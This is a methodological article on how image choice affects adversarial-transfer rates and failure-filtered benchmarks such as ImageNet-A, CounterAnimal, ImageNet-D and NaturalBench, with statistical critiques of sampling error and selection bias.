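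Picking out those 1,743 images and reporting a very high transfer rate on them would be circular. Ozbulak and colleagues also divided the images without using the attack results.

### Fragile and other images

They altered each image with uniform noise, Gaussian noise and a change in contrast, all with the same 38/255 limit as the attacks. None of these alterations uses a gradient or is designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, but at least one of them changed at least one network's predicted class on 9,615 images, which are the fragile images. The other 9,410, which the team called hard images, kept their predicted class on every network.

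The table gives the share of images that transferred under PGD for some of the 42 pairs.

| Source and target | All 19,025 images | 9,615 fragile images | 9,410 other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 48% | 75% | 24% |
| SqueezeNet to VGG-16 | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 29% | 46% | 15% |
| VGG-16 to ViT-L | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| ViT-B to AlexNet | 31% | 52% | 10% |
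| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67% | 81% | 53% |
| Mean of all 42 pairs (arithmetic) | 22% | 36% | 9% |

Attacks transfer about four times as often from the fragile half of the images. In the published rates, the two halves for AlexNet and SqueezeNet combine to 50% instead of 48%, which is more than rounding can explain, but the error hardly matters compared with a gap of 51 points.

The seven networks that defined the fragile half were also the ones attacked, so the comparison has no held-out model. SqueezeNet had the most influence on the split. Gaussian noise alone changed its answer on 36% of the eligible images, or about 6,850, which works out to 71% of the fragile half. The same noise changed each transformer's answer on only 3%, so transfers between the two transformers are the closest to a held-out test. From ViT-L to ViT-B, the transfer rate was 81% in the fragile half and 53% in the other half.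 In the opposite direction, the rates were 59% and 30%. Images on which noise changes SqueezeNet's answer are also easier to attack on a transformer.

The choice of images has much less effect on how the source models rank. Attacks from AlexNet transfer best to SqueezeNet on both the fragile images and the others, followed by those from DenseNet-121, then VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in a tie, then ViT-L and ViT-B. But the relative differences change. AlexNet's transfer rate is 1.2 times ViT-B's on the fragile images (75% against 64%) and 2.4 times on the others (24% against 10%).

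Fragile images also seem to need smaller changes. Across all images, the transfer count has a correlation of −0.67 with the smallest $\ell_2$ change that transferred, and −0.61 with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change. Part of this is automatic, because the smallest of 40 successful changes tends to be smaller than the smallest of two, even if both images need changes of similar size. Comparing images on a single target model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since each image's minimum still covers up to six source models. For transfers to ViT-B, Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images with transfer counts of at least 1, then 20, then 30, and the required changes became smaller each time.

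### Predicting fragility from a network's confidence

Attacking every image from seven networks is expensive, so the team looked for a measure that needs only the unaltered image. A classifier turns its raw outputs $z$ into probabilities that add up to one, by a formula called softmax. The predictor $Q$ divides the second-highest probability by the highest:

$$Q(x)=\frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}}=e^{-(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})}.$$

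An image with probabilities of 0.60 for "red fox" and 0.30 for "coyote" has a $Q$ of 0.5. $Q$ is close to 0 when one class has nearly all the probability, and close to 1 when the top two classes are almost equally probable. The right-hand side follows from the softmax formula and shows that $Q$ depends only on the gap between the two highest raw outputs.

| Attack | Correlation of Q with transfer count | With smallest ℓ2 change | With smallest ℓ∞ change |
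|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.58 | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| CW | 0.57 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.42 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

$Q$ is therefore a useful but imprecise predictor. It accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer count where the correlation is 0.58, and less than a fifth where it is 0.42. Pestana and colleagues found many non-robust images with a wide gap between the two highest outputs, and these moderate correlations are consistent with many such exceptions.

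$Q$ also has no clear advantage over a simpler measure, one minus the highest probability. The simpler measure correlates slightly better with transfer under PGD (0.61) and MI-FGSM (0.43), and equally well under CW. Ozbulak and colleagues prefer $Q$ because it best predicts the size of the change required, but this is true only under PGD and CW. Under MI-FGSM, the simpler measure predicts that size better.

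$Q$ and transfer may be connected partly because altered images tend to land in classes the network already ranked highly. Ozbulak et al. (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that 71% of the adversarial examples that transferred landed in one of the network's top five classes for the original image. One of those five is the correct class, so an answer picked at random from the 999 wrong classes would be among the other four only 0.4% of the time. Most transferred attacks thus replace the network's first choice with a close runner-up, and a high $Q$ means that the runner-up was already close. The runner-up is often a related class, so some images may be fragile because ImageNet contains two classes that look much alike.

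### How much of the 12.5 points is chance

In their abstract, Ozbulak and colleagues report that two random samples of 1,000 starting images can differ by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer rate. They chose 1,000 because it seemed the most common number in the ImageNet attack studies they surveyed. They drew 10,000 such samples from the 19,025 eligible images and recorded the lowest and highest transfer rates for each pair of networks. They concluded that studies can reach conflicting results even with random sampling.

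Some difference is unavoidable, because a random sample never matches its pool exactly. The standard error measures the typical miss. For a pool of $N$ images with a true rate $p$, and samples of $n$ images, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)}.$$

The first factor gives 1.58 points for a rate of one half and 1,000 images. The second corrects for sampling without replacement from a limited pool and reduces this to 1.54 points. Sample rates closely follow a normal distribution. Among 10,000 draws from this distribution, the highest is on average 3.85 standard errors above the mean and the lowest is equally far below it, so the expected range is 7.7 standard errors. The table applies this calculation to the actual PGD rates.

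| Source and target | Transfer rate (Ozbulak and colleagues) | Standard error, 1,000 images (arithmetic) | Expected range over 10,000 draws (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 48% | 1.5 points | 11.8 points |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67% | 1.4 points | 11.1 points |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 29% | 1.4 points | 10.8 points |
| SqueezeNet to VGG-16 | 20% | 1.2 points | 9.5 points |
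| VGG-16 to ViT-L | 2% | 0.4 points | 3.3 points |

Random sampling alone should therefore produce a range of nearly 12 points for pairs with rates near one half. The ranges also vary, typically by about 0.7 points for such a pair. Since 42 pairs and three attacks give 126 ranges, the largest should exceed 12 points. The published 12.5 is about what random draws of 1,000 images would produce, so it is not evidence that some ImageNet images are more fragile than others.

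The figure also grows with the number of times the team repeated the draw. With 100 repetitions instead of 10,000, the expected range for AlexNet and SqueezeNet would be 7.7 points. The difference between two ordinary samples is a better guide for comparing two studies. If two laboratories each draw their own 1,000 images from this pool, their rates for AlexNet and SqueezeNet will be within 4.3 points of each other 95% of the time. A difference of 12.5 points would occur about once in 100 million comparisons.

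An error of four percentage points can still decide whether a new attack appears to beat an old one, and smaller samples have larger errors. With 100 images, as in the 2016 study, the standard error for a rate near one half is 5 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. Much of this error cancels if both attacks start from the same images.

### Trimming the pool

Ozbulak and colleagues then removed the images with the highest and lowest $Q$ and repeated the draws. The largest range fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points, which they took as a sign that the experiments were more stable.

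The standard error formula makes that interpretation doubtful. An attack on an image either transfers or does not, so the spread between samples depends only on the overall transfer rate, the sample size and the pool size. Making the remaining images more alike has no separate effect. But trimming also shrinks the pool, and samples from a small pool contain many of the same images, which reduces the spread between them.

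| Share trimmed from each end | Images left | Expected range at a rate of 50% (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,025 | 11.9 points |
| 10% | 15,220 | 11.8 points |
| 25% | 9,513 | 11.5 points |
| 40% | 3,805 | 10.5 points |
| 45% | 1,903 | 8.4 points |

The smaller pool's share of the 4.9-point fall therefore depends on how heavily the team trimmed. At a transfer rate of 50%, a pool of about 1,600 images would explain the whole fall, because every sample would contain about 60% of the pool. If the team removed a quarter or less from each end, the smaller pool explains less than half a point. The rest would have to come from a lower transfer rate, and with a quarter removed from each end, that rate would have to drop from about 50% to about 12%. Ozbulak and colleagues report only a slight drop in the average when they removed a tenth from each end. After light trimming, then, the 12.5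 and the 7.6 would make sense only if they came from pairs with very different transfer rates.

The same caution applies to the pools the team made from one end of the $Q$ scale. The top and bottom tenths hold about 1,900 images each, so a sample of 1,000 takes more than half of either tenth, and the rates will look steady from sample to sample whatever the images are like.

Trimming can make the average size of the required change steadier, since that size is a measured amount rather than a yes-or-no outcome. The average's range fell from 1.01 to 0.71 in the $\ell_2$ norm and from 0.03 to 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$. But fragile images make up half of the eligible ones, so they are hardly outliers, and a study that discards many of them no longer estimates the transfer rate for its original pool. A larger random sample would reduce the random error while still estimating the rate for that pool.

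For AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the transfer rate is 51 points higher in the fragile half than in the other half. That is 33 standard errors, and random sampling almost never produces a difference close to that size. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 505 fragile images, give or take 15. Suppose a researcher prefers cluttered photographs and ends up with 700 fragile images. Given the rates in the two halves, the transfer rate would be about 60%, ten points above that of a random sample. With 4,000 images chosen with the same preference, the random error would halve, but the ten-point bias would remain.

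### Starting images in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use a ready-made set of images instead of drawing a new sample. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) both test on images from an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. These images are "ImageNet-compatible", meaning that they have ImageNet labels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 transfer attacks on a set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, almost certainly the same one.

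When papers use the same 1,000 images, differences in sampling cannot make their results disagree. But if the set happens to include too many fragile images, every paper that uses it has the same bias, and comparing their results will not reveal it.

These papers have also moved away from the old filter. Wang and colleagues define a benign sample as one that networks can classify correctly, but their success rate has no such condition:

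$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x^{\text{adv}}\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{\text{adv}})\neq y\big].$$

It counts every altered image in the set $\mathcal{A}$ that the target network $f$ misclassifies, including any whose original $f$ also misclassified. The fooling rate in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* likewise has all the adversarial examples created as its denominator.

The results of Wang and colleagues show this problem. They made adversarial images on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and tested them on other networks. The success rate was 36.5% against an undefended VGG-16 and 39.7% against an adversarially trained network. MI-FGSM, a stronger attack, raised the rate against VGG-16 to 57.9% but reached only 40.6% against the adversarially trained network. Probably, the trained network misclassifies more than a third of the unaltered images and neither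 attack adds much to those errors. If so, the higher I-FGSM rate does not mean that adversarial training made the network easier to fool. With the all-models-correct filter, both attacks' success rates against the trained network would probably be close to zero.

Wang and colleagues also list evaluation problems that they think researchers neglect: comparing attacks of different types, using outdated network weights, testing on images without first saving them in an ordinary file format, and ignoring the amount of computation required. They do not list the choice of starting images.

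*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests attacks on 98 undefended and 92 defended models. For ImageNet, it uses a fixed set of 5,000 validation images from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. For CIFAR-10, it uses the whole test set. With so many models, keeping only the images that all of them classify correctly would limit the set to images that even the weakest model can classify. The study instead reports the models' average accuracy on unaltered images, which gives readers a rough idea of how many errors the attacks did not cause. For a measured rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 images, compared with about 1.6 with 1,000.

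## Keeping images that fool a model

Transfer studies usually start from photographs that every network classifies correctly. Other researchers keep photographs that a network misclassifies without any attack. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They thought ImageNet's own test images were too simple and clear, and that networks could often use shortcuts on them, such as recognising a cow by its green pasture.

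### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is worse than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, classes that often appear as a backdrop (such as "valley"), and classes that overlap. They then downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife.

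The team selected images using two ResNet-50 networks. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network restricted to the 200 relevant outputs. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. The 15% cutoff removes near misses, which limits regression to the mean.

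A further filter allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to appear at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months picking out clear photographs that showed only one class. The counts for dragonflies show how much each step removed.

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left | Retention rate at this step (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – |
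| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Choice by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand was kept. The students could have picked hundreds more with more time, so this fraction does not estimate how often dragonfly photographs fool ResNet-50. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images across all 200 classes.

### Scores of the held-out networks

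Ordinary networks score about 90% or more on ImageNet's own images of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 scores about 2%, and random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.1% |
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 19.1% |
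| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the networks share weaknesses, and the scores support this. If DenseNet-121's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would do about as well on the photographs that ResNet-50 fails as on the others, but it fails almost all of them. The scores don't measure how common such photographs are, because the filter searched for them.

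Some changes to training helped a little. Starting from the newly trained ResNet-50, the team tried several ways of altering the training images. The most effective was CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another and raised accuracy to 7.3%. Training first on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, raised it to 11.4%. An adversarially trained network scored only 1.7%, so resistance to small pixel changes did not help with these photographs. The team also trained the new ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, but it still got less than 2% of the remaining images right. The failures therefore probably have no single, simple cause that a little more training could remove.

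### The penalty to the selecting model

Suppose two models each misclassify 100 of 1,000 images, and 60 of those errors are the same. Both models are 90% accurate on the full set. If a researcher keeps only the 100 images that the first model misclassified, the first model scores 0% and the second 40%. Keeping the second model's errors instead reverses these scores, so the ranking depends only on which model was used to select the images.

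For any held-out model B tested on the errors of a selecting model A,

$$\text{score of } B = 1-\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A|},$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of images that each model gets wrong. With independent errors, the two models above would share only about 10, and the held-out model would score 90%. A score of 40% is therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, even though comparing it with the selecting model's zero is meaningless.

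Held-out models can also be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose a third model misclassifies 150 of the 1,000 images but shares only 45 errors with the first. It is less accurate overall than the second model, but it scores higher on the first model's errors (55% versus 40%) because it shares fewer of that model's mistakes.

On ImageNet-A, the model used to select the images scores only slightly lower, in absolute terms, than similar models. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.00% accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50, as expected if its weights were those used for selection. A newly trained ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 each score only 2.2 points higher. The gap is small because the filter kept images that the selecting model got clearly wrong, and networks of similar ability misclassify most of these too.

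### A bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared the accuracy of many models on ImageNet and ImageNet-A. The relation between the two changes sharply at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among the most accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Test sets that were not filtered to keep images that fool a model, such as ImageNet-V2, show no comparable change.

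A simple calculation shows why a filter could produce this shape. Imagine that all models find the same images difficult, so that a better model gets right everything a weaker one does, and some more. Let $s$ be the selecting model's accuracy on the unfiltered images and $a$ another model's. On the images that the selecting model gets wrong, the other model scores

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a\le s,\\[4pt] \dfrac{a-s}{1-s} & \text{if } a>s.\end{cases}$$

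The score stays at zero until ordinary accuracy reaches $s$, then rises by $1/(1-s)$ points for each additional point. With $s$ at 90%, the rise is 10 points, close to what Taori and colleagues found. The match may be partly luck, since the ImageNet-A photographs did not come from ImageNet and real models do not agree perfectly about which images are difficult. But the calculation shows that a filter alone can produce the bend.

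ImageNet-A therefore barely distinguishes weaker networks. AlexNet gets about 133 of the 7,500 images right and the newly trained ResNet-50 about 163 (calculated figures), although ResNet-50 is far more accurate on ordinary images. Above the bend, a small gain in ordinary accuracy looks like a large gain in robustness. Taori and colleagues recommend taking ordinary accuracy into account before calling a model more robust.

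The bend also means that such a test set can quickly become easy. Taori and colleagues point to Swag, a set of common-sense language questions that its developers had filtered to be hard for existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

### Clutter, object size and a second filter

Li and colleagues suspected that networks fail on ImageNet-A because of the images' backgrounds. They took 100 of its images at random and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the images that the network got wrong, the highlighted area did not overlap the object at all.

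They then reduced the background in two ways. In the first, they trained object detectors, which draw and label boxes around objects, and took the highest-confidence label as the answer. In the second, ten volunteers cropped the objects by hand.

| Network | Whole photograph | Detector using the network | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
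| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

AdvProp is a training method that includes adversarial examples. Every network improved, including the three not used in the filter. However, cropping and resizing also enlarges the objects, many of which are small. In 71% of the photographs, the object's longer side is at most half as long as the image's, as calculated from Li and colleagues' counts.

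To separate the effect of removing the background from that of enlarging the object, the team grouped the crops by size and ran ResNet-50 on each group at an input size close to the object's original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% when every crop had the full input size. The team attributes the rise from zero to 16.9% mainly to removing the background, and the other 8 points mainly to enlarging the object.

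That division is uncertain. Each group covers a twofold range of sizes, so some objects still grew to almost twice their original size. Li and colleagues also ran this test only on ResNet-50, the model used to select the photographs. Its score starts at zero, so any change to the photographs can only raise it. They also did not test a crop of the same size that kept the background. Regression to the mean probably explains little of the rise, because the original filter had already rejected every photograph that ResNet-50 got right in any of ten crops. Repeating the size test on a network that was not used for selection would give a better estimate. Still, the table is good evidence that background and object size together cause many of the failures.

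Some images remained difficult after cropping. Li and colleagues made a second dataset, ImageNet-A-Plus, from photographs whose objects were not too small. They removed those that ResNet-50 could recognise once the object was cropped, and trimmed the rest so that the object filled a normal share of the picture. This left 3,286 images. ResNet-50 again scores 0%, while EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scores 49.6%.

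The second filter also made the set harder for held-out networks. EfficientNet-B7 scores 28.6% on the untrimmed versions of those 3,286 photographs, against 38.1% on all of ImageNet-A. Removing the smallest objects should have made the photographs easier, so EfficientNet-B7 must often make the same errors that remain for ResNet-50.

Two trained volunteers identified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 ImageNet-A-Plus images. The filter exaggerates people's advantage over networks because it removed images when a network got them right, but never because people got them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of about 90% human accuracy on ImageNet-A has a similar bias because people chose the final photographs for their clarity. Both results show that people can recognise most of the images, but neither measures how much better people are than networks at recognising ordinary photographs.

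### Wrong labels among the failures

How strongly a failure filter concentrates mislabelled images, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* found in ImageNet-Hard, depends on the selecting model's error rate. Suppose a share $m$ of the candidate images have a wrong label, and the selecting model misclassifies a share $e$ of the correctly labelled ones. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the label, the share of wrong labels among the images it fails is

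$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,e}.$$

If 1% of the labels are wrong and the selecting model has a 10% error rate, wrong labels make up 9% of the filtered subset. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, they make up 34%. Images selected by a better model therefore need more careful human checks.

Human checks removed many such images from ImageNet-A, but some remained. Li and colleagues' volunteers discarded 127 of the 7,500 photographs, or 1.7%. Some did not contain the labelled object, such as an "ambulance" photograph with no ambulance in it. Others showed two classes at once, such as a pug and a Rottweiler, although this does not necessarily make the label wrong. The volunteers could also easily have missed an animal of a similar but different species, because they knew each label and only had to draw a box around the object.

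A few bad images matter much more when networks score near the top of the scale than when they score 2%. Li and colleagues cite a score of 83.7%, about 6 points below the human estimate, for EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with extra data. They describe the extra data as 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, whereas Taori and colleagues, who tested a model of the same name, describe it as 300 million images from a Google collection.

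Differences between models at this level are hard to interpret. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, and Li and colleagues warn that training photographs collected from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A. A model trained on them might have seen some of the test images. ImageNet-A is still useful for testing networks trained only on ImageNet, but it is of little use for comparing the strongest models.

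### CounterAnimal and the models that chose its groups

Many newer models learn from pictures and text together. CLIP, the best-known example, learns to match pictures with their captions. It can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a flamingo". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on that specific list of classes.

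CLIP models do well on test sets that researchers built to expose weaknesses in ImageNet-trained networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that such sets could miss CLIP's own weaknesses. They built CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs from iNaturalist, to test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. They removed unclear or mislabelled photographs and labelled the background of each remaining one as, for example, snow, water or grass. They then measured one CLIP model's accuracy for each animal on each background, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

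CounterAnimal has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Unlike ImageNet-A, it selects whole groups of photographs, so it also includes many that the model used for selection classifies correctly. For example, that model correctly classifies 97.6% of ice bear photographs with snow and 70.9% of those with grass.

The selecting model uses a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. The table compares it with some of the held-out CLIP models.

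| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 64.3% | 45.2% | 19.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

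All 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues list are less accurate on the hard group than on the easy group, so the difference is not due only to the model used to select the images. But that model's accuracy drops the most, by 6 points more than any other's. Low overall accuracy does not explain this, since the ResNet-101 version is less accurate than that model on the easy group but drops by only 19.1 points.

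Selecting images that fool one model may also partly penalize related models. Two of the ViT-B/16 models have the same accuracy on the easy group, but the one trained on LAION-400M, the selecting model's training data, drops 4.4 points more on the hard group. Either LAION-400M links these animals more strongly to their usual backgrounds, or the filter selected associations specific to that dataset.

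The 5-point threshold was also too low to rule out chance. The average class has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. With groups of that size, a model equally accurate on two backgrounds would show a gap of more than 5 points over a third of the time (arithmetic). The average drop is much too large to be chance, but some classes may have met the threshold by chance.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately biased CounterAnimal towards CLIP's weaknesses. When they studied the effect of model size and training data, they left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M to avoid bias from the selection. They did not take this precaution when comparing CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks, which they found more robust on CounterAnimal. They call this result surprising on their project page, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*

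The worked example above suggests that this comparison does not show whether CLIP models or ImageNet-trained networks depend more on backgrounds in general. Only a CLIP model was used to choose the groups, and the order might have been reversed if an ImageNet-trained network had chosen them. The comparison does show that the two families fail on different photographs, and that earlier test sets were unfair to ImageNet-trained networks in much the same way as this one is unfair to CLIP models.

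Critics have questioned whether backgrounds cause the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps above 5 points for the CLIP models it tested, and argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, object size and confusion between similar animals. These factors can differ between groups. For example, a bird against the sky is often further away than a bird on the ground. The paper's own benchmark combines each of 33 classes with every background on a fixed list, rather than choosing backgrounds by a model's accuracy.

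Researchers still use CounterAnimal, though often for other purposes. *SwordBench* (2026) trains and validates on the easy group only. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, and shows each animal on only one background during training. It tests whether a model still recognises the animals when the backgrounds change. This test relies less on the original accuracy gap, but its photographs still come from groups chosen using a CLIP model.

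### ImageNet-D and generated images

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated many candidate images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, then kept the images that three versions of CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 all got wrong. After human checks, 4,835 images remained.

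Among the held-out models, ImageNet-trained networks scored between 8% and 13%, and other versions of CLIP scored about 22%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that these scores are up to 60 points below the same models' ImageNet accuracy. Before filtering, however, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of the images correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet. For that model at least, the unusual backgrounds and materials did not make the images difficult as a whole, and nearly all the difficulty comes from the filter.

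The team also filtered ImageNet itself for images that the selecting models got wrong, and tested three held-out models on the result.

| Held-out model | All ImageNet images tested | ImageNet failures | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did even worse on the filtered ImageNet photographs than on the generated images. Wrong labels may explain part of the gap, because the team describes human checks for ImageNet-D but none for the filtered ImageNet set. Either way, ordinary photographs selected because they fool a model are at least as hard for these three as the generated images.

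Zhang and colleagues also tried using between one and eight models to select the images. Held-out models scored lower as the number rose, though the decline slowed after four. A score on ImageNet-D therefore depends on the use of four selecting models as well as on the tested model's ability.

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave them only two options for each image: the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP's ViT-L/14 rated most likely. LLaVA's score of 49.7% is not comparable with CLIP's 21.9%, because CLIP had many more classes to choose from. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance, while CLIP did far better than chance.

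LLaVA is also only partly held out, because it processes images with CLIP's ViT-L/14, which helped to select the images and supplied the wrong option. LLaVA's low score may mostly repeat CLIP's failure. The ImageNet-trained networks are a better test of whether models share failures, although ResNet-50 was one of the four models used to select the images. Zhang and colleagues also report 10.2% for a baseline ResNet-50, close to the scores of the other ImageNet-trained networks. This was probably a separately trained copy, since a model used for selection should score zero.

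Further training that included generated images the selecting models had classified correctly raised a ResNet-18's ImageNet-D accuracy from 8.6% to 27.9%. Many of its earlier errors may therefore have come from a lack of training on generated images.

### NaturalBench and pairs that confuse CLIP

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies a failure filter to questions about photographs. It starts with captioned photographs and looks for pairs that both CLIP and another matching model, BLIP-2, confuse. If $S(i,t)$ is a model's score for how well caption $t$ fits image $i$, the model matches a pair correctly when

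$$\min\{S(i_0,t_0),\,S(i_1,t_1)\}>\max\{S(i_0,t_1),\,S(i_1,t_0)\}.$$

A pair remains a candidate if both models fail this test. ChatGPT then reads the two captions and writes questions whose answers differ between the photographs, such as a question answered "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Two people answer each question, and the question stays only if they agree on the correct answer.

Many apparent model failures can be faults in the data. In the first stage, the filter found about 2,000 pairs in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, but annotators discarded about 800 of them (about 40%) because one caption could describe both images. CLIP and BLIP-2 had failed on these pairs, which had no clear right answer.

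According to the paper, the questions challenge vision-language models "without specifically targeting any". This is true of the models that answer the questions, because none of them helped choose the photographs. They are better held-out models than ones that do the same task as the selecting models. But CLIP and BLIP-2 chose the photographs, and many vision-language models use CLIP to process images. Such models may find these pairs unusually hard to tell apart, while a model with an unrelated image component could have an advantage.

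*NaturalBench* reports that leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, scored at least 50 points below people, who scored above 90%. Its strictest measure gives a point only if a model answers two questions correctly for both photographs. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four answers right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so a model can score low even if most of its individual answers are right. The measure also prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "yes". GPT-3.5, which answered without seeing the photographs, did no better than chance even after training on half of the questions.

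## Sorting images by agreement between models

A failure filter discards every image that the models used for selection get right. Researchers can instead keep the whole benchmark and sort its images by how many models classify each one correctly. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) sorted ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way to find out why networks differ in how they classify images.

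They started from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and changed one aspect of its training at a time. Some changes were minor, such as a different random start, a different order of training images, or one extra epoch (a full pass through the training images). Others were larger, such as halving the training data or replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121. The networks' accuracies stayed between 65.9% and 71.5%.

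Two networks that are each right on 69% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 57% of them by chance. Meding and colleagues therefore used error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means that the two networks always succeed and fail together, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate models as the share of results that one model would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently.

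Every variant had an error consistency of around 0.7 with the original ResNet-18. Switching to DenseNet-121 made hardly more difference than the tiny random variations that graphics cards introduce.

### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. These included a vision transformer, CLIP, the highly compressed SqueezeNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a network trained on pictures with artificial textures. They called an image "trivial" if every model classified it correctly and "impossible" if none did. Of the validation images, 46.0% were trivial, 11.5% were impossible, and 42.5% were in between. The shares for 13 ResNet-18 variants were similar, at 48.2%, 14.3% and 37.5%.

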